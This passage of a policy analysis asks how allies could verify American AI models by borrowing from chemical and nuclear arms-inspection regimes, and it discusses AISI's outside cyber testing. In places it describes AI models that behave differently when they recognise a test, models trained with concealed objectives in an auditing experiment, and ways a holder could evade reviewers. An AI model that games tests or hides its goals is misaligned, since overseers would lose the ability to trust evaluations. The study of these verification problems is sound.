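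Under its revised confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three classes by the harm a leak could do. A leak of *restricted* information would harm the treaty or a member state, a leak of *protected* information could cause substantial damage, and a leak of *highly protected* information would cause serious damage, for example to national security or commercial secrecy. Samples, site photographs and diagrams of a chemical process may all fall into the highest class. The state that provides the information chooses its class, but it cannot use that choice to conceal a violation or to block reports that the treaty entitles other members to receive.

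If a member state alleges a leak, the Director-General must promptly investigate. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity, which would allow them to be prosecuted in a national court. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. A commission hears disputes between a member state and the OPCW over confidentiality breaches. According to the OPCW, it has 20 members, whom the member states appoint for their expertise and who do not represent their governments.

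These remedies would give an AI company limited comfort, because punishing an inspector does not undo the leak of a training method to a competitor. The OPCW policy's rule for observers may be more useful to allies. A government that sends an observer is fully responsible for that person's conduct, and must ensure that a leak would carry penalties comparable to those its own officials would face. Under a similar rule, a British reviewer who leaked an American training method would face punishment in Britain. That would partly offset the difficulty of suing a foreign government.

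Hackers can also steal inspectors' notes. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the organisation had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the roughly five months since the Council's previous session. This risk is a good reason to leave sensitive AI records on the holder's premises, as the treaty allows for site plans.

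### Many routine inspections and no challenge

In 2025, OPCW inspectors carried out 200 routine industry inspections in 39 countries. They visited 11 sites that handle the chemicals of greatest concern (Schedule 1), 59 that handle chemicals on the treaty's two other lists, and 130 other chemical plants. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned in March that rising costs and travel restrictions might prevent it from completing all 210.

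Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that by November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that operational activities would pause in December. Allies who want to review American AI should probably pay for their own reviewers, since a body that relied on American money could stop working if the United States didn't pay, even if it never formally refused access.

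States have the right to request a challenge inspection, but Tucker found that none had done so in the treaty's first five years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba accused the United States. Greengarden still called the idea "uncharted territory" in the 2020 paper *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and no government appears to have requested an inspection since. The OPCW has still kept preparing for one, and reported to its members on its readiness in July 2025 in an *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*.

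Sudan is the latest country where governments have held back. The United States accuses its army of using chemical weapons in the civil war that began in 2023. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, Washington imposed sanctions, and Sudan set up its own committee to investigate. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General told the Council that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and had no authority to act on his own initiative. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) noted in September that any member state could trigger a challenge inspection. At the end of November the Council was still examining the allegations. Sudan won a seat on the Council in 2024 and will lose it in May 2027, as Matiashe reports in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure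 on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Tucker writes that a government may hesitate because of political considerations, the need to protect its intelligence sources, and the fear of a retaliatory inspection. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, observes that a challenge "insinuates suspicion". The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. Some of the officials and analysts Tucker describes feared that an unused right would lose its credibility.

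Most of these reasons would apply at least as strongly to an ally. A Dutch or Japanese government that accused an American developer of hiding a model would be accusing a country it relies on for defence, and might have to reveal the source of its suspicion. An allied agreement should therefore rely mainly on scheduled reviews, in which questions about undisclosed models are routine. A right to short-notice inspection could still be worth having, but allies should not expect to use it often.

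Allies should also expect the United States to reserve the right to refuse inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a challenged state no right to refuse an inspection, as *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* notes, although managed access can narrow it. But the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which put the treaty into American law, lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. A president who used this power against a valid challenge would be acting legally under US law but breaking an international obligation. Congress attached this exception even to a treaty that also binds America's rivals, so it would probably want one for a review of the country's most valuable technology.

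### The same measures in an AI project

Suppose the Dutch government suspects an American developer of using a new model internally without running the safety tests it had promised. The developer agrees to a visit but wants to protect its training methods. The table shows how the developer might adapt the treaty's measures and what it could offer in place of the access it withholds. These equivalents are illustrative, and no government has adopted them.

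| Chemical inspection | AI equivalent | What the holder could offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Removing papers from offices | Taking research notes and files on other projects out of the building's review area | A list of the removed files, with a reason for each |
| Covering equipment | Blacking out training settings in a log, but leaving dates, computing power and approvals | A look at a few blacked-out lines that the reviewer picks |
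| Logging off computers | Closing internal dashboards and staff chat during the visit | A brief look at one screen that the reviewer picks |
| Testing samples only for listed chemicals | Reporting a pass or fail on agreed tests, without scores or transcripts | A second run of the tests with some of the reviewer's own questions |
| Choosing buildings at random | Opening the records of 20 training runs that the reviewer picks at random from a list of 200 | Interviews with staff who worked on the other runs |
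| Admitting a single inspector | Letting one named specialist read how the developer trained the model | Written answers to questions from the rest of the team |

The pass-or-fail result is perhaps the most attractive of these to a holder, because it reveals so little. Nuclear inspectors have developed devices that give this kind of answer. But chemical inspections show what a restricted test can miss. Chlorine, which the Sudanese army allegedly used, is an everyday industrial product and is not on the treaty's lists. An analysis that reported only listed chemicals would leave it out, even if the sample came from a chlorine bomb. An AI test would likewise miss a danger that neither government thought to list. A pass also conceals how close the model came to failing, which a ministry that wants early warning would like to know.

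Random selection, which a reviewer could also apply to individual log entries, works only if the reviewer chooses from a complete list. Chemical inspectors can check a list of buildings by walking round the site or looking at a satellite photograph. A reviewer can't check a list of training runs by sight, and will never pick a suspicious run that the developer has left off the list of 200. The developer would therefore need to support the list with another record, such as the total computing power its data centres used, so that omitting a large run would create a discrepancy between the two.

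The treaty's timetable would be too slow for digital evidence unless allies changed one of its rules. Five days would give a developer time to prepare its site carefully, but also to edit its records if it were dishonest. Monitoring the exits would not prevent this, because a person can delete a file without leaving the building. Monitors would also struggle to spot someone carrying files out, because the terabyte of weights in the earlier example fits on a pocket-sized drive and the treaty exempts departing staff from searches. The closest equivalent to exit monitoring would be a duty to stop deleting or altering records from the moment the request arrives. Reviewers could then examine a copy that the holder made at that moment.

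Allies would also have to decide who does the inspecting. OPCW inspectors work for an organisation to which both sides belong, and none of them comes from either country in the dispute. In the AI example, the Dutch officials who raised the suspicion would also investigate it, and they might have the interests of a Dutch AI company to consider. One solution would be a joint team of specialists from several allied countries, with the Netherlands sending only an observer. The developer might find such a team easier to accept, but people from more countries would learn whatever the team learned.

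### Evidence that the owner did not write

Chemical inspectors can collect physical evidence, an advantage that no wording of an agreement can give AI reviewers. Toxic chemicals contaminate soil, walls and containers, and break down into substances that a laboratory can recognise. Inspectors who take their own samples can therefore check a site owner's declaration without relying on the owner's honesty.

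The OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, but Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons, as Koblentz recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026). Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* adds that the OPCW has never been able to confirm that Syria's original declaration was complete. After Assad fell in December 2024, a new government let inspectors visit undeclared sites. A sample they took at one site in August 2025 tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. Samples from another site, which they visited in November, contained signs of nerve agents.

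Physical evidence can also disappear. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place while the two sides arranged a safe visit, but the cylinders were gone when the team arrived on 27 January 2026. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The OPCW says the team still found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders. An edited log may leave no such traces unless its designers built it to show changes.

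Most evidence about an AI model comes from its developer, whose staff run the tests, whose computers produce the logs, and whose managers record why they approved a release. A reviewer with only this evidence is like a chemical weapons inspector who has a declaration but no sample. Other sources can partly fill the gap. The model's answers to the reviewer's own questions are new evidence, provided that the developer has connected the reviewer to the right model. Electricity bills and records of chip purchases, which come from other companies, can indicate how much computing a developer has done, but not what it was for. Former employees may be the best source. In Syria, people who had worked on the chemical weapons programme told inspectors where to look.

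Chemical inspectors also check compliance with a defined prohibition, so both they and the host know what they are looking for. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The definition covers every toxic chemical except those intended for permitted purposes, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Inspectors still have to exercise some judgement because the definition depends on purpose. A tank of chlorine, for example, is legal at a waterworks but may be illegal at an airbase.

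No comparable rule exists for AI. A developer that builds a model able to break into computer networks has not violated any agreement with the Netherlands, and the same ability helps defenders find flaws in their own software. The lack of a rule also undermines managed access. The treaty lets a host hide only what has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and requires inspectors to collect only facts that bear on the suspected violation. Without a defined violation, neither side can say which documents are relevant, so there is little limit on what the holder could black out or the reviewer could demand.

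Allies could avoid this problem by agreeing on a short list of commitments that a reviewer can check. A developer might promise to test every model above a certain size before using it internally, to offer a particular model only to approved customers, or to tell allied governments about a dangerous test result within a week. Each promise would involve a limited set of records, so the reviewer would know what to request and the holder of those records would have to explain why it was hiding any of them. The list would not cover unforeseen dangers. To learn about those, allies would still depend on the holder to volunteer information, or on testers who are free to look beyond the list.

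## Nuclear inspections designed around a secret

Chemical weapons inspectors can often work around a host's secrets, because secrets such as the design of a covered missile have nothing to do with toxic chemicals. Nuclear inspectors may have to examine the secret itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not use civil nuclear plants to make weapons, inspects machines whose design is confidential. Anyone who verifies the dismantling of a nuclear weapon would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one. An ally that wants to assess an American AI model without its weights faces a similar problem. Governments have had a working system for inspecting the confidential machines since the 1980s, but they have only prototypes and exercises for verifying warheads.

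### Short-notice visits to centrifuge plants

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Power stations generally run on low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20%. Uranium above that level is highly enriched and could be used in a bomb. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a cylinder, so that the heavier atoms collect at the edge. One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators pipe many together into *cascades*. The same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material (Laughter, 2009, *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*).

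Inspectors wanted to see inside the cascade halls, but operators wanted to keep their centrifuge designs secret. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors in. They could check the outside, but that gave no assurance that the plant was enriching uranium only as far as it had declared. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disputes over such issues delayed a standard approach to inspections for more than a decade.

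In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began negotiating a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The six called their effort the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that after two and a half years they settled on *limited-frequency unannounced access*, a small number of surprise visits to the cascade halls.

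The negotiators made the task easier by designing the visits to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium, which they agreed was a greater danger than theft of low-enriched uranium. An operator who wanted to make bomb material in a plant built for reactor fuel would probably have to change the pipework, for instance by connecting cascades in series so that the gas passed through more centrifuges. Inspectors can look for such changes without opening any centrifuges.

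Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, describe how the visits work. The IAEA typically makes between 4 and 14 a year, and asks to enter the hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays. Once inside, inspectors may:

- look for undeclared equipment that feeds uranium in or draws it off;
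- check whether the operator has reconnected cascades in series;
- measure the enrichment of the gas through the walls of the pipes;
- wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium;
- take samples of the uranium itself, although this seldom happens in practice.

Inspectors compare the hall with reference photographs to see whether anything has moved. The photographs show sensitive details, so the albums stay at the plant in a cabinet that both the IAEA and the national authority have sealed. Durst and colleagues tell plant designers that the IAEA does not need to verify the internal design of the rotors, bearings or housings. An IAEA guide suggests fixed inspection routes that let visitors see the pipes but not the confidential technology. It treats curtains and covers as a fallback for items the operator cannot protect by restricting access.

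According to Laughter, two hours was chosen because it gives the operator enough time to protect proprietary information but not enough to remove all the evidence of illicit activity. The compromise works because an operator can hide such information behind a curtain in minutes but cannot quickly rebuild a cascade.

Narrowing the question also left gaps, because the original approach did not try to detect undeclared uranium that an operator might run through the plant, or undeclared activities elsewhere. Inspectors have taken swipe samples from surfaces inside cascade halls only since 1996. The IAEA guide warns that some plants could now produce a significant quantity of bomb material faster than experts once assumed. According to Laughter, by 2009 the approach looked too labour-intensive for the larger plants then under construction, and specialists had begun updating it.

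The six governments were on friendly terms, and most would be obvious candidates for an allied AI arrangement, but they still found it hard to agree. Walker's archival research shows that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which ran a joint enrichment venture, struggled to form a common position. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors over Almelo. A negotiation this slow would last through several generations of AI models.

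### Checking a warhead behind a barrier

Inspectors cannot verify a warhead without measuring the secret part itself. The gamma rays from its plutonium would help show that the warhead is genuine, but they would also reveal the material's exact composition, which the owner may regard as secret. An *information barrier* is a device meant to confirm that the warhead is genuine without revealing that composition. It measures the item, compares the data with a criterion both sides have agreed on, and displays only the result, such as a green or red light.

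The criterion can take two forms. An *attribute check* tests for agreed properties, for example whether a container holds weapons-grade plutonium or more than a certain mass of it. A *template check* compares the item with a reference warhead and reports whether they match. Attributes are simpler to agree on, but a plain lump of plutonium might pass. A template is harder to imitate, but inspectors need to know that the reference warhead is real, because if the host supplies a fake, every copy of that fake will pass.

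Britain and Norway began to design an information barrier together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes their work as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state to collaborate on such research. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited what they could share, since Britain may not help other countries to build nuclear weapons and Norway may not seek such help. They therefore swapped roles for their first exercises. Norway, which had no warhead secrets to leak, played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and British officials played inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons.

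In the scenario, Torland had ten bombs left and invited Luvania to watch it dismantle one. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive material that stood in for plutonium. The main exercise took place in Norway in June 2009, after a first visit in December 2008. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation, was the independent observer. The hosts confiscated phones and watches, escorted the inspectors, and checked every note they wrote on numbered pads. Host staff took the measurements while the inspectors supervised. The inspectors could use their own computers only at a station outside the secure area.

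The jointly designed device consisted of a radiation detector and a battery-powered electronic unit. It showed green if it detected the declared material and red if there was too little or none, then deleted the data. Each country built one prototype. The inspectors used the system four times, and each time it confirmed that the stand-in material was present.

Between measurements, the inspectors relied on seals to show that nobody had opened a container or taken anything out of the building. They mixed glitter into glue, put some on each seal and photographed the random pattern. Later they flicked between old and new photographs on a screen to spot differences. The comparison worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts also made mistakes, sometimes letting the inspectors outnumber them, which gave some inspectors the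 chance to take measurements unsupervised.

By the end, the inspectors were highly confident that the object that went into the store was the one they had first seen, but they could not confirm that it had ever been a bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the *initialization problem*. The device could show that a container held a certain material, and the hosts provided redacted papers with serial numbers and dates, but neither proved that the object was the weapon Torland had declared.

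### When secrecy defeats the inspection

A further exercise, in December 2010, went less well. This time Britain hosted, at its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norway sent the inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors received no plans of the building, and the hosts described it so ambiguously that the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. The hosts also would not discuss how they had built the weapon container, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal or a radiation detector would work on it. The inspectors left without a suitable plan for future inspections, although the hosts had mostly followed their instructions.

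Afterwards the two governments distinguished between trust and confidence, based on work with King's College London. *Trust* is a positive expectation about another party's intentions, and *confidence* is a judgement that rests on evidence. One state can trust another to keep a promise yet have little confidence in its own ability to notice a breach. The Netherlands or Japan could easily be in this position with an American AI project. Inspectors may also mistake their trust in friendly hosts for confidence in the process, and hosts and inspectors did grow friendlier during the 2009 exercise.

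Britain and the United States are close allies, yet their own warhead dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily confidence could be disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

The British and Norwegian engineers then adapted their device to plutonium. It checked whether the ratio of two isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, was above an agreed threshold, without displaying the ratio. In 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams each, and they later improved the analysis. In 2015 the two governments still described it as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

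### The double trust problem

When the light turns green, the host needs to know that the device has not secretly stored or transmitted what it measured, and the inspector needs to know that nobody has rigged it to turn green for any object. The inspector would like to take the device home after the measurement and examine it, but by then it may contain the host's secrets. If the host keeps it under guard instead, as the host would prefer, the host's engineers could tamper with it. Labrum, Philippe and Goldston describe this double trust problem as unsolved for electronic information barriers in *Superheated Bubble Detector Test Bench for Zero-Knowledge Warhead Verification*.

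Earlier agreements tended to favour the host. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, only the inspected side could operate measuring devices, at the inspectors' request (Greco, 1991, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). This stops inspectors from taking extra readings but does not show that the device gives true readings.

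If both sides design the device together, choosing the parts and writing the software jointly, neither has to accept a machine that only the other understands. Britain and Norway used ordinary commercial components and a modular layout that an inspector could check easily. They wrote the software in two versions, one in a high-level programming language and one in low-level assembly code, to find out which was easier to verify. But an agreed design does not prove that the finished device follows it.

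Random choice between duplicates can provide better evidence. If the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices, the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine away to dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 90% chance that it will be among the nine. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector will find the evidence, provided the alteration is detectable. The host reveals no secrets, because the nine devices have never been near a warhead. The British-Norwegian design allowed a version of this. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. Afterwards, they could potentially check every module except the one that had processed the data.

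Seals protect a device between its inspection and its use. They are useful only if the inspectors add a mark that the host cannot reproduce, such as the glitter. Otherwise, the host could replace the whole seal. A government also has the time and resources to find a weakness in almost any seal. Norway and the United Kingdom thought their seals might be adequate for a short period but wanted new ideas for longer periods.

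In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers are hard for either side to approve and may reduce confidence in future agreements. They suggest a method that avoids recording the secret.

### A zero-knowledge check with small numbers

In cryptography, a *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) applies the idea to a physical object. In its template check, the host sends beams of neutrons through a reference warhead and through the item under inspection, and detectors on the far side count the neutrons that get through. These counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior. To prevent this, the host loads the detectors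 beforehand with counts that form the picture's exact complement, like a photographic negative.

The table shows an invented example with three detectors and a target of 1,000. The host preloads each detector with 1,000 minus the count it expects from a genuine warhead.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count from a genuine warhead | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| Preload | 800 | 500 | 100 |
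| Total with a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Count from a fake | 400 | 500 | 700 |
| Total with the fake | 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine warhead produces about 1,000 in every detector, the same as an empty beam would, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. The inspector can detect the fake because its totals in detectors A and C differ from 1,000 by more than chance would explain.

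Real counts vary by chance, and this variation could reveal the secret if the preloads were fixed. A random count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the host preloaded exactly 800 in detector A and 100 in detector C, only the count of neutrons that passed through the warhead would vary, by about 14 in detector A and 30 in detector C. An inspector who saw enough repeated measurements could work out the hidden counts from this difference. The preloads therefore have to vary by chance too, so that the total in each detector varies by about 32 whatever is inside the warhead.

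A dishonest host could tailor a preload to the fake. Detectors preloaded with 600, 500 and 300 would bring the fake in the table to 1,000 everywhere. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns one set of detectors to the reference warhead and the other to the item under inspection. A host that prepared one honest set and one tailored set would have a 50% chance of guessing the assignment. If it guessed wrong, the genuine reference would produce totals of 800, 1,000 and 1,200, and the fake would fail too. With fresh sets each time, the chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 32 after five rounds and about 1 in 1,000 after ten.

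The method reveals nothing only when the items match. If the total is 1,200, the inspector learns that 200 more neutrons got through than the host had allowed for. An honest host could therefore expose part of the warhead's design by using the wrong preload or positioning the warhead badly.

Barak and colleagues first studied the method with computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a physical demonstration using *bubble detectors*, which contain a gel that forms bubbles when exposed to neutrons. The host can preload the detectors by exposing them to neutrons while the inspector is absent. Because they contain no electronics, the host cannot reprogram them after the inspector has chosen a set, and the inspector cannot use them to eavesdrop electronically on the measurement. The system could confirm that two objects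 were identical within the accuracy of the experiment. This is good evidence that the physics works, though an experiment with test objects does not show that the system would work in a weapons plant.

The method still needs a genuine warhead as a reference. Inspectors might pick one at random from a missile on active duty, because a country is unlikely to defend itself with fakes, but they would have to keep track of it for years. Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that the method would make tracking harder between inspections. But they thought choosing the preloads and equipment at the last minute could be valuable in a verification system.

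### What an AI reviewer could borrow

The simplest lesson for AI from the centrifuge system is to look for signs of a forbidden activity that inspectors can see without learning the secret. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres, including satellite images, energy measurements and site inspections. An allied reviewer could count chips and check their power use without reading any training code. But Wasil and colleagues caution that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

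A template check is well suited to answering whether the model in use is the one the holder tested, which allies are likely to ask. The tested version would serve as the reference. Computers can compare two files by calculating a short digital fingerprint of each, which is far easier than firing neutrons at a warhead and has no random error. The comparison may be too exact, however, because a minor repair changes the fingerprint just as a completely new model would. The two sides would therefore need to agree which updates call for new tests. The initialization problem would also remain, because matching fingerprints would show that two files were identical, but not that either file was the model running the company's internal agents.

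The double trust problem arises whenever an ally tests a model on the holder's computers. Suppose a Japanese institute sends its test software to an American developer. The developer may worry that the software will copy the weights, while the institute may worry that the answers come from a different model. They could design the software together and let the institute choose at random which of several identical servers to use. An AI server would be much harder to take apart and check than a small box of standard components, so the nuclear work provides a procedure but little assurance that it would succeed. Sealed evaluation, in which the test runs inside protected hardware, is an attempt to solve the same problem.

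Neither kind of nuclear check suits the question of whether an AI model is safe. A warhead inspector has one narrow question to answer and, in a template check, a trusted object for comparison. Nobody has a complete list of attributes that would make a model safe, or a reference model that everyone accepts as safe. Comparing a new model with last year's would show that it had changed, but not whether the change was dangerous.

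An attribute check could work for a narrower question. For example, the two sides could agree that a model passes if it fails to break into a particular test network in 20 attempts. The result would still be weaker evidence than a plutonium measurement, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is testing it.

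Zero-knowledge methods are designed to reveal only the answer to a question fixed in advance. They could help confirm a specific promise, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size. But like any list of agreed tests, they would miss unforeseen dangers.

Reviewers would also need some general knowledge of the project for any of these checks to be useful. The Norwegian inspectors in 2010 could not plan a measurement because they did not know what the building was for. An allied official who received a green light for one model would have a similar problem if they did not know which other models the developer had, where they ran and who approved their release. A list of models in use and a diagram of the release process would let the official decide which model to ask about, while revealing little about how the developer trains them.

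## Testing a model that the tester does not hold

Unlike a nuclear inspector examining a warhead, someone testing an AI model can give it almost any prompt and see the output while the model stays in the holder's data centre. Britain's AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested American models this way for several years. AISI dates the growth of its testing team to November 2023, and soon afterwards it began joint tests with its American counterpart.

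### What AISI receives and reports

According to Country News, AISI gets access to advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it temporarily lost some of that access in 2026. For a cyber test, AISI builds a simulated company network, called a *cyber range*, in its own research environment. The model then works through the range as an *agent*, meaning it runs programs, reads the results and decides what to try next.

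For these tests, AISI can switch off a model's cyber *classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this as common practice in frontier testing. The model may still refuse a task because of its training.

AISI can also read a model's raw reasoning, at least for some purposes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had full reasoning for every model they analysed, although for two Anthropic models most of their runs came with summaries only. They had no detailed information about how the developers had trained the models. They changed what a model read and observed what it did next, which does not require fine-tuning or a view of the model's internals. This level of access is roughly the third rung on the ladder for allied officials.

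Outside testers can have very little time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week. AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. The advice was useful, but anyone who relied on the public report got it after the model was on sale.

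### The hardest simulated network

The November tests used a range called Zero Energy, which took AISI five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy, which followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend to companies.

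| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

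The task was easier than a real attack because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. A defender who noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run might have shut it out. The effect of the setup error is harder to assess, since GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in and the extra access was therefore clearly not enough on its own.

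The comparison with earlier models is probably the most useful part for an ally. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Eight months later, two models from a different developer could break into a hardened network without help.

AISI also concluded that its results supported a rating of "Critical" for both models' cyber ability on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can attack hardened targets from start to finish with novel strategies, given only a general goal, or that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems. Before the release of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that rating on the basis of its own preliminary tests.

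Another outside tester found a large but less dramatic improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. Zero Energy counts only a complete break-in, so a model that gets most of the way scores the same as one that makes no progress. A ministry that saw only AISI's figures might think the danger had appeared suddenly, while Irregular's graded tests would have given it some earlier warning.

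### What a failed test leaves open

A successful break-in proves that a model can break in, even if the tester knows nothing about its internals. Failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 28% chance of failing 12 attempts in a row (0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times). An attacker who can afford a few hundred dollars per attempt could keep trying.

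Testers can also stop too early. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that when AISI ran The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, performance was still rising at the limit. A tester with a smaller budget would have underestimated the model. The holder can restrict testing by capping queries to guard against distillation, and a low cap would also make its model look safer.

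The same tests show that a report on an earlier version of Mythos would have been a poor guide to a newer one. The earlier version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, though with so few attempts luck could explain some of the difference. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had solved.

A developer can change a model's performance without retraining it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies, warns evaluators about this. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), lists several ways a tester can end up with a degraded model. The provider may, for example, limit how much text the model can take in, or store its weights at lower precision to save money. The guidance advises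 evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores. This check will catch an honest mistake, but not a developer that publishes scores for a weakened version and then gives the tester that same version. Ruling that out would take technical proof of which model is running.

Some behaviour appears only after weeks of real work. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before deploying Mythos Preview widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged later, in monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but cannot be the main means of control. If Anthropic's own staff could not find the behaviour in a day, a visiting institute with four days would probably struggle too.

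### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on outputs alone. A tester who sees only outputs learns how a model responds to the inputs they tried, but has little basis for predicting how it will respond to others. Gradients let a tester search systematically for inputs that cause harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has learned not to show, and activations may help explain why it gave an answer.

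Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have what they called *outside-the-box* access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Like Charnock and colleagues, they thought developers could provide all this without handing over the weights. They wanted auditors to state what access they had, so that readers could judge the findings.

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both kinds of extra access, the result does not show how much each contributed. An ally that could search the training data but not examine the model's internals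 might have done nearly as well, although American developers would be reluctant to allow that too.

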